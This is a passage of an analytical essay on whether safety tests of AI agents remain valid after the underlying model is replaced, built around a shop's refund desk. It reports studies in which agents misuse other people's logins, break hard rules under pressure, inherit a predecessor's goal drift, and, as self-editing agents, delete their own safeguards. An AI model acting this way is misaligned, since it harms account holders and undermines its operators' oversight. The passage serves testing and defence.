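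This is standard mathematics, but it applies only if α, γ and σ stay constant, the correction is proportional to the drift, and the session is long enough for D to settle. The theorem's main condition, γ > α, is also weak because it ensures only that average drift stays below 1, which is true of any score that cannot exceed 1.

Bhardwaj's own measurements fit the theory less well than the paper suggests. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169, whereas under the equation drift should, on average, change fastest at the start and then level off. In another experiment, each model's mean drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery, even though recovery is supposed to limit drift. Even if the theory held, all three constants would depend on the model, so the shop would have to measure them again for a new planner.

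The composition theorem covers a chain in which agent B works on agent A's output. It has four conditions:

- A's output has the form B expects.
- A's guarantees, together with a check at the handoff, imply B's preconditions.
- B's policies don't forbid anything that A's policies allow.
- A's recovery actions leave B with an input it can accept.

If agents A and B satisfy their contracts with probabilities pA and pB, and the handoff between them works with probability ph, the chain satisfies a combined contract with probability at least pA × pB × ph. For five agents at 95% each and four handoffs at 98% each, this lower bound is about 71%.

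Using this product also requires assuming that, once B receives a compliant input, its success doesn't depend on what happened inside A. Bhardwaj considers this true when the agents use separate model instances or different providers. That separation isn't enough for the refund desk, where a convincing but wrong proposal can mislead a reviewer from any provider.

### Whose probability is it?

Bhardwaj reports results on 200 scenarios and 1,980 sessions, which are evidence of different things. The scenarios are prepared records of five to eight steps with the violations already marked, and no language model took part. Bhardwaj's software found every marked violation, so it applies its rules consistently.

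The 1,980 sessions used real models, but every session used a single contract for a financial adviser or a version of it with parts removed. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers complied. The main experiment gave seven models the same contract and ten tasks, for 30 sessions of six turns each. A separate experiment measured recovery in four of the models over 12 turns.

| Model | Average share of hard rules satisfied | Soft violations per session | Recovery success over 12 turns |
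|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 6.07 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 5.23 | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 5.57 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 6.10 | not tested |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 6.77 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 6.50 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 6.83 | 17% |

If an operator replaced GPT-5.2 with Mistral Large 3 and left this contract unchanged, hard violations could rise from zero to an average of 4.23 per session.

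None of these columns gives p, the share of sessions in which no hard rule fails. The first column is an average over rules and turns. The published figures imply six hard rules, so each six-turn session involves 36 checks, and DeepSeek-R1's 99.5% means about five failures in 30 sessions. The share of sessions without a failure could then range from 83%, if the five failures occurred in different sessions, to 97%, if they all occurred in one.

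The soft violations are harder to interpret. Sessions without the contract had at most 0.3 each, and Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that had been there all along, much as a test suite reveals bugs. But the same evaluator checked the sessions without the contract against the same rules, so it should have found those violations there too. It seems more likely that adding the contract to the instructions made the models break more soft rules, or that something in the measurement differed between the two groups.

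The hosting service mattered too. With the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions failed because words such as "prohibited" in the contract triggered the filter. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter.

The contract sets the required value of p, but any estimate of p applies only to one model with particular instructions, filters and tasks. Bensalem and colleagues likewise write that if someone updates or replaces the model in their three-layer architecture, the structure of the contracts carries over, but the probabilities must be re-estimated from new runs.

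They also concede that yes-or-no guarantees make no sense for such a system as a whole, because both the model and its surroundings are unpredictable. Even probabilities are hard to estimate for a fixed model, since each step of a run depends on the steps before it. The shop can avoid part of this problem by counting whole cases instead of steps, if nothing, such as a file of notes, carries over between cases.

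They also propose a contract whose guarantee weakens only slightly when its assumptions are slightly breached. This requires a measure of the distance between two behaviors, and nobody has a suitable one for the meaning of language. "Approve this refund" and "do not approve this refund" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings. The architecture is also limited to single agents and doesn't certify messages between them, so it doesn't cover a refund desk where one model reads another's prose.

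### How much the instructions leave open

Most developers rely on written instructions rather than formal contracts. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to requirements that the instructions omit. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the output against all 20.

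In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travelers about the weather when it matters. An instruction such as "Escalate if you see signs of fraud" is also conditional.

Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had not asked for skimmable text would have had no test for it.

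The refund desk could lose something more important this way, such as a list of earlier refunds that its approvers had come to rely on.

Stating every requirement in the prompt has limited benefit, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent list of all requirements, testing every one, and choosing again which to include in the prompt whenever the model changes. They tested single answers rather than agents, and newer models may follow long lists better. The advice still seems sound, because the list of requirements doesn't depend on the model.

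Written principles can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The answers diverged substantially for more than 70,000 of the requests.

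Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of intended behavior. All five failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where they mostly agreed and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers take these shared failures as a sign of faults in the spec itself, and they found contradictory and ambiguous principles when they read examples. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so two models can both comply and still treat a user differently.

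Each pair of the three models that did the checking agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But a refund policy that requires the planner to settle complaints quickly and to be alert to fraud contains the same kind of conflict, and a new planner may resolve it differently.

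Rules that a company marks as absolute leave less room for interpretation, but models still differ in how often they break them. *BMMS* (2026) tested several models on the Model Spec's hard constraints. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them under pressure and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, while two models from outside OpenAI violated 22.0% and 23.2%. So the shop can't assume a planner will follow a document well just because the planner's own developer wrote it.

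### Counting runs

If nobody can specify the planner's behavior completely, the shop can at least measure how often the desk breaks a requirement. The calculation that gave about 2,000 clean runs for the 0.15% limit works for any number of runs. If n independent runs produce no violations, solving (1 − v)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

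If n independent runs are all clean, they support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean runs support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. The 30 clean sessions of GPT-5.2 in Bhardwaj's experiment support only a rate below about 10%, assuming that repeating ten tasks three times counts as 30 independent runs.

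One violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. This matters because the shop's privacy test must allow some violations to accept a desk whose true rate is 0.10%. The shop would need about 32,000 runs, with up to 36 violations allowed, to accept such a desk about four times in five and one at the 0.15% limit no more than one time in 20.

The model calls might be cheap. Bhardwaj's sessions averaged $0.0074 each in the main experiment, so 32,000 would cost about $240 at that price. Finding 32,000 realistic cases and judging the results is much harder. Yang and colleagues' automatic judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time, which is good but far too inaccurate to measure a rate of 0.1% on their own. If a judge raised false alarms in 1% of runs, staff would have to review 320 false alarms and would still not know what the judge had missed.

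Bhardwaj suggests stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear enough, and calculates that this takes 150 to 300 sessions instead of 18,445. But the 18,445 sessions are for estimating a rate to within one percentage point, while the 150 to 300 are for distinguishing 95% compliance from 90%, which an ordinary fixed-size test could do in about 290. Stopping early is still worthwhile, but it saves far fewer sessions than it appears to. Compliance of 95% is also far too low for the privacy claim.

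The 3/n rule also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose one customer in 500 attempts fraud, and the shop tests 3,000 cases drawn from ordinary traffic, of which only about six involve fraud. If the planner escalates all six, the shop can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 39% of frauds. Fraudsters change their methods once they learn what works, so even a large sample of past frauds may not represent future ones.

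### Borrowing old results

When the shop replaces the planner, its count of clean runs goes back to zero. The old runs are evidence about the old planner's violation rate, and nothing in the mathematics connects that rate to the new planner's. To reuse the old runs, the shop needs an additional argument linking the two rates.

The best argument is that the model couldn't have affected the result, as with the tests of the payment code. Where the model does matter, the shop could run both planners on the same cases and count how often their results differ in a way that matters for privacy. If d is that share, then

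v_new ≤ v_old + d,

because the new planner can violate the requirement only where the old one did too or where the two differ. Unfortunately, d is also an estimate. With 3,000 clean old runs and 3,000 comparisons without a relevant difference, the bound is 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%. The shop would get a better bound of 0.1% by judging the same 3,000 new results directly. Comparison is useful mainly when it is easier to notice a difference than to recognize a violation.

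The shop could also count each old run as a fraction a of a new one. With N clean old runs and n clean new ones, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n + aN). If N = 3,000 and a = 0.1, the shop would need 2,700 clean new runs rather than 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%.

It is hard to justify a value for a. The shop would need a record of many earlier replacements in which the violation rate barely changed, and it has probably made only one or two. For a model from another company, the spread in Bhardwaj's results suggests a value close to zero. A minor update from the same provider might justify a higher value, but the two versions of GPT-4o that differed so much in skimmability were less than three months apart.

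### The optimists' reply

Much of this is less of a problem for narrow agents. Their builders don't need to specify everything a language model might do, because they can give it a small job and only a few possible outputs. The findings of Yang and colleagues offer some support for this, since models did best on format requirements and on requirements stated alone.

The refund desk could take this approach by having the planner return only an amount, one of four decisions and a reason code from a short list. Ordinary code would supply the order number, write the reply to the customer from a template, and show staff the facts from the database. The planner could no longer put another customer's address in a reply, because its output would have no field for one. A program could check the format of every proposal in live use, so the shop wouldn't have to estimate how often the format is wrong.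 The approver study would also depend much less on the planner's writing.

Customers with unusual problems, however, would receive stiff replies or have to wait for staff. For many shops, that would be a reasonable trade-off for a privacy claim that is much easier to maintain.

Escalation benefits less, because "Refund, 80 euros, damaged item" is a valid output even if the customer is lying and the planner should have noticed. For a judgment like this, the tightest specification the shop can write is probably a set of past cases, each with an answer that experienced staff agree on, and a pass mark. To be 95% confident that a planner misses fewer than 5% of such frauds, the shop needs to test it on about 60 fraud cases and see no misses. The set also needs honest cases, or a planner that escalated everything would pass.

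The shop can reuse this collection for every new planner, but it has to score each planner separately. It should hide some of the cases from whoever writes the planner's instructions, and add new cases as fraudsters change their methods. It should keep cases that staff can't agree on in a separate list, because it has to decide on a policy before it can test whether a planner follows it.

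## Experiments that replace the model and keep everything else

Several research groups have run larger versions of the experiment that scored two planners on the same fraud cases. They keep an agent's instructions, memory, tools and tasks fixed, change only the model, and measure how the agent's behavior differs. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the better experiments also run the old model twice. A difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of one model.

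### One set of instructions, three models

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent resists pressure to break company rules equally well after its model changes. It uses one scenario from each of the 12 regulated domains in PACT, a set of workplace scenarios in which someone pushes an AI assistant to ignore a rule. Each scenario is run with no pressure, with urgency, with a manager's demand, and with an argument that the rule doesn't apply. The prompt either only states the rules or also orders the model to follow them. This gives 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 test items.

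Each run began with a general question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose one of several actions in the scenario, and chose again after someone challenged its answer. Another language model judged whether the final choice complied with the rules. Three models with public weights took turns in the agent, each in four setups:

- with a persona (four principles, such as following policy even when it is inconvenient) and a memory of three occasions on which the agent had resisted pressure
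- the same again, in a fresh session
- without the persona and memory, but still with the scenario's own rules
- with the persona, the memory and a note saying that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not.

With five runs of each item, the total came to 3 × 4 × 96 × 5 = 5,760.

| Model | Compliance with persona and memory | Compliance without them | Gain in points (95% interval) |
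|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | about 91% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | about 93% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | about 94% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

Compliance fell by 3.3 percentage points when GLM replaced Gemma and by 2.5 points when DeepSeek replaced Gemma. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, while two sets of runs with the same model differed by at most 0.8.

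These effects are small in percentage points, but switching from Gemma to GLM more than doubled the share of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. However, Kang and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from 0.1 to 5.3, so it barely excludes zero. A standard correction for just the three pairs would widen each interval by about a fifth, and this difference would probably no longer be significant.

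The experiment found no drift between GLM and DeepSeek, but it was too small to rule drift out. The interval for the difference between them runs from −1.8 to 3.5, so the true difference could be as large as either of the differences involving Gemma.

The clearest finding is that the persona and memory text raised Gemma's compliance but made no significant difference to the other two models. Gemma had the lowest compliance of the three without this text and the highest with it. A shop that had tested the text on Gemma would have good evidence that it reduces violations, but that evidence would no longer apply if the shop switched to GLM, even with the text unchanged. The note about changed infrastructure had no significant effect on any model.

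Asking the models about their intentions did not help predict violations. In every run, including those that ended in a violation, the answer to the opening question scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment to the rules. The question was general, and one about a specific policy might have separated the models better, but nobody tested that. An operator who asks a new planner about its intentions before deploying it will probably be told that it always follows policy.

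The study also covers only 12 scenarios, with variations, and the agents picked their actions from a list. A refund planner writes its own proposals, so it can break a rule in ways no list includes.

### Format failures between versions

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) looked for more ordinary failures. It gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, running each prompt three to five times by hand through Claude's web interface. Code for logging users in and querying databases was mostly stable across models. Results were less stable for prompts that asked for output in a fixed structure. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped with errors too early on some tasks.

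A total score can rise while one category like this gets worse, so Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for each category of risk. This is good advice for the refund desk, whose four claims can fail independently.

The study is too small to measure how often updates cause regressions. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, and the next day the same model name produced one that failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation could explain the failure equally well, because identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, a failure rate as high as 45% is still plausible after five passing runs. The web interface also doesn't let users fix the exact version or settings, so the researchers couldn't confirm that only the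 model had changed.

### Overlapping safeguards

Operators often write several rules against the same danger. This is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell which rules are effective, and a new model may depend on different ones.

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent operates accounts on services such as Amazon and Gmail. The agent has notes containing login details. In some tasks, which serve as traps, one of the logins belongs to somebody else. The agent causes harm if it uses that login for anything beyond signing in, or changes anything in the other person's account. Its instructions contain four safeguards:

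- **Owner label:** every note begins with the name of the person it belongs to.
- **Credential check:** the agent may use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own login details.
- **Account check:** after signing in, the agent confirms that the account belongs to the requester.
- **General rule:** the agent uses only the requester's logins and never acts on another person's account.

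The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. The table gives the results of eight combinations for two models on the same trap tasks.

| Safeguards in the instructions | Harm with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Harm with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| All except the owner label | 0% | 37% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13% |
| Credential check only | 2% | 60% |
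| Account check and general rule | 10% | 33% |
| General rule only | 23% | 47% |
| Account check only | 45% | 40% |
| None | 73% | 60% |

This set had only 30 tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the two models clearly differ. Either the owner label or the credential check is enough by itself with DeepSeek, while no single safeguard is enough with Qwen3-30B, where the credential check alone has no measurable effect.

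So and colleagues call a set of safeguards protected if the harm rate is at most 5%. They define its margin as the smallest number of safeguards whose removal takes the rate above 5%. If h(T) is the harm rate with the set of safeguards T, the margin is

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }.

With DeepSeek, the full set has a margin of 2. Any one safeguard can fail without harm, but if the owner label and the credential check both fail, the other two don't prevent it. With Qwen3-30B the margin is 1, because losing the owner label alone can lead to harm. Switching from DeepSeek to Qwen3-30B therefore halves the margin even when the instructions stay the same. A test of the complete instructions doesn't show this difference, since it gives 0% harm for both models.

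A similar problem arises when someone deletes a safeguard while the old model is still in place. Suppose the agent uses DeepSeek and the operator removes the owner label. The other safeguards still prevent the harm, so tests before and after the deletion look almost the same. The researchers call such a deletion masked. The harm rate after a masked deletion is at most 5% by definition, so four trap tasks would reveal new harm with a probability of at most

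1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%.

Masked deletions added harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, so a test of four tasks would detect the harm about 6% of the time. A larger test wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent is still safe under the current model. The deletion has reduced the safety margin, which tests of the complete instructions don't measure.

### Harnesses that looked equally safe

So and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that improve themselves by editing their own instructions. Such an agent proposes an edit, tests it on a batch of tasks, and keeps it if it meets an acceptance rule. People do much the same when they shorten a prompt that has grown too long.

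In most of the experiments, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each of eight rounds. A batch contained 40 tasks, of which about four were traps. The loosest rule accepted a deletion if the new version solved more tasks than the old one. A stricter rule used a paired significance test, based only on the tasks that exactly one version solved. If there are four such tasks and the new version solved three, the loosest rule accepts the deletion. But if each of the four were decided by a coin toss, the new version would solve at least three with a probability of 5/16, or 31%, so the paired test rejects the deletion. If the new version had solved five out of five, the probability would be 1/32, or 3%, and the deletion would pass.

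With DeepSeek in the agent, the loosest rule accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired test accepted 4%. The researchers then took the final harnesses that were still safe under DeepSeek and ran them with other models. With Qwen3-30B, agents misused logins in 30% of runs if the harness came from a rule without a significance test, and in 0.4% if it came from the paired test.

One harness's acceptance rule checked every trap task in the batch for new harm, but it accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the credential check. The agent then misused logins in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

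This is strong evidence that two harnesses can look equally safe with one model and differ greatly with another, but weaker evidence about the replacements operators actually make. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of AppWorld's ordinary tasks, and few companies would choose it for this job. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could do the tasks, the difference between the two groups of harnesses was only 0.025, with an interval from 0 to 0.07. An operator who upgrades to a more capable model may therefore lose little or nothing from a reduced margin. The danger is greater for one who switches to a cheaper model or keeps a weak one as a fallback for outages.

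The paired test also protected the harnesses largely by rejecting nearly every edit. Four of its six final harnesses still had all four safeguards, and the other two had lost one each. When an edit really improved the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, the test accepted it only 8% of the time.

The paired test gave much less protection where a safeguard made the agent worse at its job. In a second simulation, an agent with a limited number of steps deleted old entries from a computer system, so asking the owner before each deletion often left it unable to finish. Removing that safeguard produced a real gain, so the test correctly accepted the change. With GPT-6.1 Sol, all six harnesses lost the safeguard this way. Larger batches can make this loss more likely because they allow the test to detect smaller gains. When a safeguard reduced success by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it with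 batches of 20 tasks, and none did with batches of 40.

Keeping the safety text unchanged doesn't always help either. In three runs on the AppWorld agent, GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, left the written login rules untouched, but in two of the runs it turned the notes template into an instruction to sign in with the stored details. DeepSeek caused no harm with these harnesses. With Qwen3-30B, they led to misuse in 7 of 80 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original harness. Three GEPA runs are only a case study, but they show why an operator can't judge a harness by comparing its safety rules before and after an edit.

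A model's default behavior can also act as a safeguard. In a simulated retail service desk, So and colleagues deleted the sentence telling the agent to ask for confirmation before changing anything. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. A shop that saw this result might reasonably shorten its prompt by removing that sentence, but it would then depend on behavior that the next model might not share. The two other models tested behaved the same way, so the experiment doesn't include a replacement that failed.

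### Testing with each safeguard removed

The best remedy in So and colleagues' experiments was to test the harness with each safeguard removed in turn. Their strictest acceptance rule kept an edit only if the new harness solved more tasks and the harm rate stayed at or below 5% when any one remaining safeguard was removed.

None of the six AppWorld harnesses lost its protection under this rule, whereas five of the six did under the loosest rule. With Qwen3-30B, misuse averaged about 4%. An audit that used a similar number of test runs but tested only the complete harness also kept all six safe under DeepSeek. Its harnesses solved somewhat more ordinary tasks (44% compared with 37%), but their misuse rate with Qwen3-30B was 21%.

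The removal tests worked best when the researchers ran them with the replacement model, Qwen3-30B. The rule then accepted no deletions, and the model caused no misuse with the resulting harnesses. An operator who already has access to the new model should therefore repeat the tests with it instead of relying on the margin measured with the old one.

For the refund desk's privacy claim, the shop might have four written safeguards: a customer's name on every record, an instruction to the planner to use only the current order, an instruction to leave addresses out of replies, and an instruction to the reviewer to compare names. The shop would run its privacy cases four more times with the new planner in a test environment, leaving out a different safeguard each time. For each removal, 300 runs without a violation would support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, by the 3/n rule. That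 makes 1,200 runs in total. If one removal caused many violations, the shop would know that the new planner depends on that safeguard and could add a backup for it. Testing every pair of removals would take six more sets of runs.

Because So and colleagues used only 30 runs per removal, a harness with a true harm rate of 10% would still pass about 18% of the time. Their rule checks whether a safeguard is present but doesn't compare its wording. When a language model was free to rewrite the instructions, it weakened the credential check in all three harnesses, and the rule accepted the changes. In the simulation with limited steps, the rule kept every harness safe, but the harnesses' task success rate was 35 points lower than with the loosest rule. Where safeguards reduce task success this much, an operator may do better to enforce the most important one in ordinary code.

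### A new model with its predecessor's records

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the fixed text. A live agent's memory is different because the previous model produced much of it. The refund desk's file of customer notes could already pass one customer's address from the old planner to the new one. Several experiments suggest that records can also pass on working habits.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents sequences of linked tasks, such as buying products that had to be compatible with earlier purchases and fit the remaining budget. Partway through each sequence, they replaced the model and gave the new one a full record of its predecessor's reasoning, actions and results. They compared the new model's performance on the remaining tasks with its performance when it had done the earlier tasks itself.

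Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's record and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 percentage points from the record of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Across all model pairs and tasks, the change in the new model's score had a correlation of 0.93 with how much better or worse its predecessor was. Inherited mistakes explain only part of this, because the correlation was still 0.91 in cases where both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks.

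The new models also picked up their predecessors' ways of working. On its own, Qwen3.5-27B often mentioned the budget and the need to verify things while it shopped, but after it inherited the smaller model's record, it did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. A planner that checks less often because its predecessor seldom checked would be a problem for the refund desk, though the experiment didn't measure safety.

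Summarizing the old record reduced the transfer of habits but had mixed effects on scores. Averaged over the three kinds of task, it raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 23.7% to 29.9% when that model replaced Qwen3.5-4B. When the smaller model replaced the larger one, summarizing cut its score from 28.6% to 14.7%, because it lost good examples and useful facts. The transfer might be weaker for organizations that use commercial models, because major providers generally don't reveal a model's raw reasoning, and removing the reasoning from the records also weakened the transfer.

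Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something closer to a safety requirement. Their agents managed a simulated investment portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to favor companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in. The newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly over 30 steps.

Each newer model then took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the stated goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further. In another version, in which the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift. The main takeover test started every model from the same record of drift, and similar experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that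 the effect depends heavily on the setting. Even so, a test that starts with an empty memory can't establish how a model will behave after it takes over another model's half-finished work.

Telling a model to follow past behavior can make records of harmful actions more dangerous. In *History Anchors* (2026), several leading models made safe choices despite such records, but usually chose harmful actions once told to stay consistent with them. The note about changed infrastructure in Kang and colleagues' study also told the agent to continue according to its past decisions. It did no measurable harm, but the memories in that study described only good conduct. The refund desk should be wary of telling a new planner to carry on as before unless it has checked what the old planner did.

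### Notes that leave things out

Records can also omit information that a new model needs. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small models on 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. In one condition, a model summarized each history in its own words. In another, it entered the facts in fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Each model then answered the questions from its own records and from the other model's.

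| Model answering | Own notes | Other model's notes | Own fixed fields | Other model's fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 47.5% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 33.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With free-form notes, Qwen scored 13.3 points lower when it inherited Llama's notes than when it used its own, and Llama scored 9.9 points higher when it inherited Qwen's. The planned test was whether replacement causes an average loss of more than 5 points, measured relative to each model's score with its own notes. It didn't, because Llama's gain roughly canceled Qwen's loss. The average is of little use to a shop, because a shop replaces its planner in only one direction.

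Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the shortfall in accuracy to the stage where a model writes the notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6% of the facts needed for the answers and Llama's only 64.5%. A better model can't recover a fact that its predecessor left out. When the researchers had a model rewrite the inherited notes without the original history, the new model never regained 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original history available, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories. Llama reached it for none, because it ran out of space before it finished writing.

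The fixed fields transferred almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed them around the kinds of events in the made-up histories. A real shop can't list every fact that will matter later. The models also searched the two record formats differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

A change elsewhere in the memory system can cause similar losses. Many agents find old records with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that a program can search for similar texts. When Goyal and Ray installed a new version of such a model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they converted all the old records, but by only 5.0 points if they converted half. The system reported no error in the second case because both versions produce vectors of the same length.

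These results suggest that the refund desk should store facts that bear on fraud, such as the number and dates of earlier refunds, in fixed database fields rather than in the planner's notes. They also suggest keeping the original messages and order records for as long as the shop's privacy obligations allow, so that a new planner can rebuild the notes. The shop should test the new planner with a copy of the real notes, because a test with an empty file would miss both the omissions and the old habits.

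### One pair at a time

These experiments provide several clear failures, and one is enough to refute the general claim that test results survive a change of model. The experiments can also support the narrower claim that results carry over for a particular pair of models, task and harness. For example, the fixed-field records worked about equally well whichever of the two models had filled them in.

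These experiments can't show how often safety assurances fail to carry over in live systems. Kang and colleagues found drift in two of three pairs, but the pairs weren't a random sample of replacements, and the results aren't independent because the same three models make up all three pairs. Even with a random, independent sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the share of replacements that cause drift would run from 9% to 99%.

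Researchers also tend to choose conditions that will reveal a failure if there is one. So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves and state that they didn't aim to estimate how often real systems lose safeguards. Unlike in these experiments, operators who replace a model in a live system often rewrite their instructions to suit the new one, which may repair some failures and introduce others. A good estimate would need results from before and after many real replacements, including the uneventful ones that nobody has a reason to report.

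The shop can decide without that estimate. It needs to compare its two planners using its own cases, reviewer and notes, and it should run the old planner twice to learn how much the results vary without any replacement. It has to finish both of the old planner's runs before the provider retires it.

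## Experiments on safeguards enforced outside the model

Written instructions that keep an agent safe under one model can fail under another, so engineers often enforce the most important rules in ordinary code. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that agent safety in general should work this way. Their harness would block dangerous actions and require evidence, such as test results, before accepting a task as finished. They claim that such a contract doesn't depend on trusting the model. If they are right, evidence that the contract works should still apply after an operator replaces the model.

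### Why the argument can leave out the model

Suppose the refund desk's payment code keeps a record s of all refunds and approvals so far, and let P(s) mean that the record respects the refund limit. The shop needs three facts:

1. P holds before the agent starts.
2. Money moves only through actions that the payment code has checked and recorded.
3. The payment code allows an action only if P will still hold afterwards.

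P then holds after the first action, and therefore after the second and every later one. None of these facts depends on the planner, so the conclusion covers any output from any planner, even one that is trying to steal. A behavioral test covers only what one model did during the test.

Security engineers call the second fact complete mediation. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, explain that every access to a protected object must pass through the authorization that governs it, and that the agent must have no other way to act. They suggest running the agent in a sandbox, with no access to credentials and no network connection except to its model's provider. A replacement can break this condition. Suppose the new planner's provider offers a web search that runs on its own servers, and somebody turns it on. The planner could then include a customer's address in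 a search, and the request would bypass the shop's permission system.

The third fact holds only if the check is correct, and a new model can expose an existing mistake in it. For example, the payment code might read "1.000" as one euro while the bank reads it as one thousand. If the old planner never wrote amounts that way, the shop would not have noticed. Testers should therefore try every input the format permits, including those the current planner never produces.

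The requirement must also depend only on information available to the check. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that propose how a chemical plant should recover from a fault. A simple check can confirm that a valve exists and that the plant can reach the proposed state. It would still accept a temperature that the cooling system can't achieve, because it contains no model of how the plant heats and cools. Vyas and colleagues recommend a simulation for such cases. The refund desk's payment code has no such simulation for checking whether a customer is lying.

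### Three models in an investment-briefing system

In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested the idea on an agent that answers investors' questions about large Korean companies. Its code holds 113 approved statements, each linked to a source, and selects a few for each question. A language model turns these into an answer with a fixed structure. If the model's output is missing or malformed, a template program writes the answer from the same statements.

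The researchers tested three models in this writing role and left everything else unchanged. Each model answered 30 questions three times, for 270 runs. The harness enforced five requirements: a complete audit record, working source links, suitable follow-up questions, no internal identifiers in the answer, and no advice to buy or sell.

| Model | Runs meeting all five requirements | Runs in which the template took over | Runs passing every check, including those on the model's writing |
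|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 of 90 | 16 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90 of 90 | 1 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 of 90 | 19 | 59 |

The five requirements held in every run, but the quality of the model-written parts varied more than chance would easily explain. Some answers lacked required content or references to the approved statements. The table also implies that at least 36 runs failed a check without triggering the template, so the system recorded those faults but left the model's answers in place.

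The perfect score is not very surprising, because three of the five requirements barely involve the model. Code writes the audit record, attaches the links and generates the follow-up questions. The refund desk's payment tests also barely involve the model. Only the rules about identifiers and investment advice constrain what the model writes, and the 30 questions were not designed to make it break them.

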